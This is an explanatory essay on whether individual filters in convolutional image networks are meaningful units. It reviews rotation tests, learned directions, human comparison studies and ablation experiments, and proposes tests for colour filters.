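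A ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each filter separately. If $A$ is 1 and $B$ is −1, the ReLU outputs 1 and 0. If we rotate by 45° first, the two values become 0 and −1.41, and the ReLU sets both to 0. The filter axes determine which information the layer discards, so how features line up with them can affect training.

This makes alignment possible but doesn't guarantee it. Bau and colleagues found many fewer interpretable filters when they trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's responses during training. The network still had the ReLU, and its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% instead of 50.0%). They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. But ResNets also use batch normalisation, and they had more concept detectors than any other architecture in the comparison.

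Another explanation is that the task favours certain axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) builds on work from 2024 by Khosla and colleagues, who found that single units in networks can respond much like single units in brains. If the axes were arbitrary, we would not expect two systems that represent the same information to divide it among their units in the same way. According to the theory, hard tasks have so few good solutions that systems which perform them well end up with similar units.

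The Gabor and colour-contrast filters that recur in the first layers of image networks fit this idea. The evidence is weak for colour, though, because untrained first-layer filters also tend to respond more strongly to some colours than to others.

### Would rotation matter for colour?

Few filters in conv5 respond mainly to colour, so the 80% drop mostly concerns other concepts and might not carry over to the first layer.

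We might expect random mixing to have a smaller effect in conv1 than in conv5. Before the ReLU, a random mixture of conv1 filters is itself a possible first-layer filter, and nearly every such filter responds more to some colours than to others. An object detector in conv5 depends on many earlier steps, and mixing it randomly with other filters can easily make it less selective.

Trained colour filters could still match Broden's names better than random ones. A rotation would also mix colour filters with edge filters, so more units would respond to patterns as well as colours. Running the same test on conv1, before and after the ReLU, would show how much the trained axes matter for colour.

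### Good parts of a combination

The rotation test compares filters with random directions, whereas Net2Vec compares them with a direction trained to detect a particular concept. A single filter can therefore detect a concept better than a random direction does but worse than the trained one.

Fong and Vedaldi found a correlation between a filter's own score and its weight in the combination, which helps to reconcile the two results. The correlation was much less common in conv1 than in conv5, but was already significant for 69% of concepts in conv2 and 81% in conv3. Labels on single filters are therefore often a reasonable guide to which filters matter for a concept, even where no single filter is enough.

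The correlation doesn't show that filters are better units of analysis than other directions. After a rotation, any new axis close to the trained direction for "dog" would probably detect dogs fairly well and also get a large weight. Repeating the calculation in a rotated layer would show whether the correlation is stronger for real filters.

Besides comparing scores, Fong and Vedaldi suggest measuring a filter's contribution to a concept by its share of the total weight:

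$$\frac{|w_k|}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

This measure can differ from the scores. In the made-up layer with weights of 1.5 for bright red, 1 for dark red and −2 for orange, the orange filter has the largest share of the weight, at 44%, although it is useless for detecting red. Such contributions are left out of the correlations, which treat every negative weight as zero.

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, similarly accept that filters are easier to interpret than a random basis, but still regard the code as distributed. Their method uses a second, invertible network to translate a layer's responses into groups of numbers, with one group for each concept. This translation can be nonlinear, whereas Fong and Vedaldi's method can only add up weighted responses, which they name as a limitation.

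### Asking people to compare filters and directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested whether people find learned directions easier to make sense of than single filters. They chose 80 filters from 43 layers of ResNet50. For each one, they collected the 300 photographs that excited it most and described the layer's responses to them as sums of ten directions:

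$$A \approx Z D^{\mathsf T}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0$$

Each row of $A$ holds the layer's responses to one input, the columns of $D$ are the ten directions, and $Z$ gives their strengths. No number may be negative, so directions can only add to one another. This tends to leave few of them active at once, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Colin and colleagues kept one direction from each set of ten, the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs.

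Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a filter or direction and nine that barely did. They then decided which of two further images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Of the 560 people recruited, 393 passed the practice and attention checks. Each of them completed 40 trials, giving 15,720 responses.

In the first experiment, participants could sometimes succeed without recognising the feature. If the weak images were all monkeys, for example, participants could pick the image without a monkey. The second experiment therefore matched the subject matter of the weak and strong images as far as possible. The third kept this control but replaced four of the nine images on each side with synthetic ones designed to excite the filter or direction.

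The table gives the share of correct answers and the advantage of directions in percentage points. Colin and colleagues give the advantage as a number for layer4, ResNet50's last block of layers, and show it in charts for the other blocks. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes a quarter of the 80 filters came from layer4.

| Experiment | Directions | Filters | Advantage in layer4 | Average advantage in earlier layers (estimate) |
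|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 83.5% | 78.8% | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| Photographs with matched subjects | 85.1% | 76.2% | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Matched subjects, some synthetic images | 80.0% | 74.1% | 18.9 | 1.6 |

Directions did better than single filters in all three experiments, and their advantage grew significantly with depth. The small difference in earlier layers is more relevant to simple features such as colour. It suggests that people lose little by studying filters one at a time in those layers, at least when they want to understand what activates a filter most strongly.

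How the directions are chosen also matters. In the first experiment, Colin and colleagues tried a second rule, which kept the direction that was most often strongest across 2,900 photographs instead of 300. Participants then got 81% right, which was not significantly better than with filters. They continued with the rule that had worked better. This makes their first result, which was only just significant, less convincing than the later two, which tested that rule again with other participants.

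These results don't contradict the rotation test, because the directions were learned from the network's responses and not chosen at random. But the nine strong images came from the top 150 of 50,000, so the results, like those of Szegedy and colleagues, don't show how well a filter or direction tracks a feature across ordinary images. Colin and colleagues call their score a loose proxy for interpretability, noting that people who group images correctly may not be able to explain why the images belong together.

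### Readable is not the same as used

A filter can detect a feature without affecting the network's output. For example, if a layer had a perfect filter for red but every weight connecting it to the next layer were zero, the network would give the same answers without it. Trained combinations of filters may also play no part in the output, because researchers fit the weights after the network has finished learning, and the network may never combine its filters in that way.

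Removal experiments test this by setting the response of a filter or direction to zero and measuring how the output changes. Colin and colleagues removed each feature in their study and measured how far the class score fell for the 300 images that activated it most. Removing a direction lowered the score significantly more than removing a filter in every block except layer1, the earliest, and the difference grew with depth.

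The comparison somewhat favours directions, because a direction can combine the responses of many filters. If 16 filters each respond with a strength of 1, removing one filter moves the layer's response vector by a distance of 1, while removing the direction that weights all 16 equally moves it by 4. Removing the direction could therefore reduce the output more even if the direction had no special meaning. A fairer test would also remove random directions that carry the same amount of activity.

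Directions have a further limitation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that a direction alone doesn't determine what the network does with it, because its strength also matters. In a network with ReLUs, increasing the strength of a layer's responses can switch later filters on or off. If a later filter computes $\max(0, d - 0.5)$, where $d$ is the strength of a direction, it outputs 0 when $d$ is 0.4 and 0.3 when $d$ is 0.8.

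### Do selective filters matter?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether filters that respond mainly to one class of image are especially important. They measured class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the average response to the filter's favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average response to all the others. A filter that responds to a single class scores 1, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

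Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time from three kinds of network. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it, with a correlation of 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective filters was no more damaging than removing others. They concluded that selective units may not be necessary for a network to perform well.

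They also found that networks that had memorised random labels depended more on single units than networks that had learned real patterns. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst.

Members of the group behind Network Dissection replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). They agreed that removing a selective filter barely changes overall accuracy, but showed that it can badly damage the recognition of particular classes. Their main example is a conv5 filter for beds in an AlexNet that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

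Overall accuracy averages over all 365 classes, so a drop of 23 points in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the filters in conv5, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a filter for waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall scenes by 50 points.

Zhou and colleagues measured the damage from removing a filter by the accuracy lost in the worst-affected of 365 classes. This exaggerates the damage, since some class will lose accuracy by chance, but it does the same for the random directions from a rotated layer that they used for comparison. Removing a filter still damaged its worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, both in AlexNet's conv5 and in the last block of ResNet18. This is stronger evidence for the filter axes than the number of matching labels, because it concerns what the networks use.

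The same experiments show that recognising a scene class also depends on a fairly small group of conv5 filters, some much more important than others. When Zhou and colleagues removed the filters most important to a class one after another, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five filters and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random filters made almost no difference.

Training affects how concentrated these sets are. Dropout switches off random filters during training, so the network can't rely heavily on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to conv5, information about classes spread across the filters and far fewer of them matched a concept. Accuracy was about 2% lower. Filters in conv4 became more important to individual classes, apparently compensating for the change.

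*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) extends this approach by using individual units to break down how a network recognises a scene class into the visual concepts that matter for it. This breakdown works only to the extent that training produces interpretable units, and how to encourage such units remains an open problem.

### What removal would show about colour

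Neither side of this debate reports results for colour filters separately. Morcos and colleagues state that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. This matters for colour because a filter that detects only red might respond to fire engines, tomatoes and many other things. If its average response were 0.6 for fire engines and 0.2 for the other classes, its class selectivity would be only 0.5. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that filters that match a concept well tend to contribute to many classes.

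The greyscale test showed that VGG-M uses colour. To find out whether it relies on single filters to do so, one could remove the colour filters in its first layer one at a time and check whether accuracy drops on classes that depend on a particular colour. The natural comparison would again be to remove random directions with the same amount of activity.

Removing one filter at a time could understate its importance, because a network may have two filters that do the same job and still work when either one is missing. The result also depends on how the filter is removed. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average response harmed the network's performance more than setting it to zero.

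Colour is a particularly useful case because of its opposite pairs of filters, such as $R - G$ and $G - R$. Removing $R - G$ takes away its signal for red but leaves the signal for green in $G - R$. Removing the difference between the two outputs leaves only the strength of the contrast, so the two filters no longer distinguish red from green. If removing $R - G$ harms only classes with red objects, later layers probably use the two filters as separate detectors. If it also harms classes with green objects, later layers probably use the contrast between the two.
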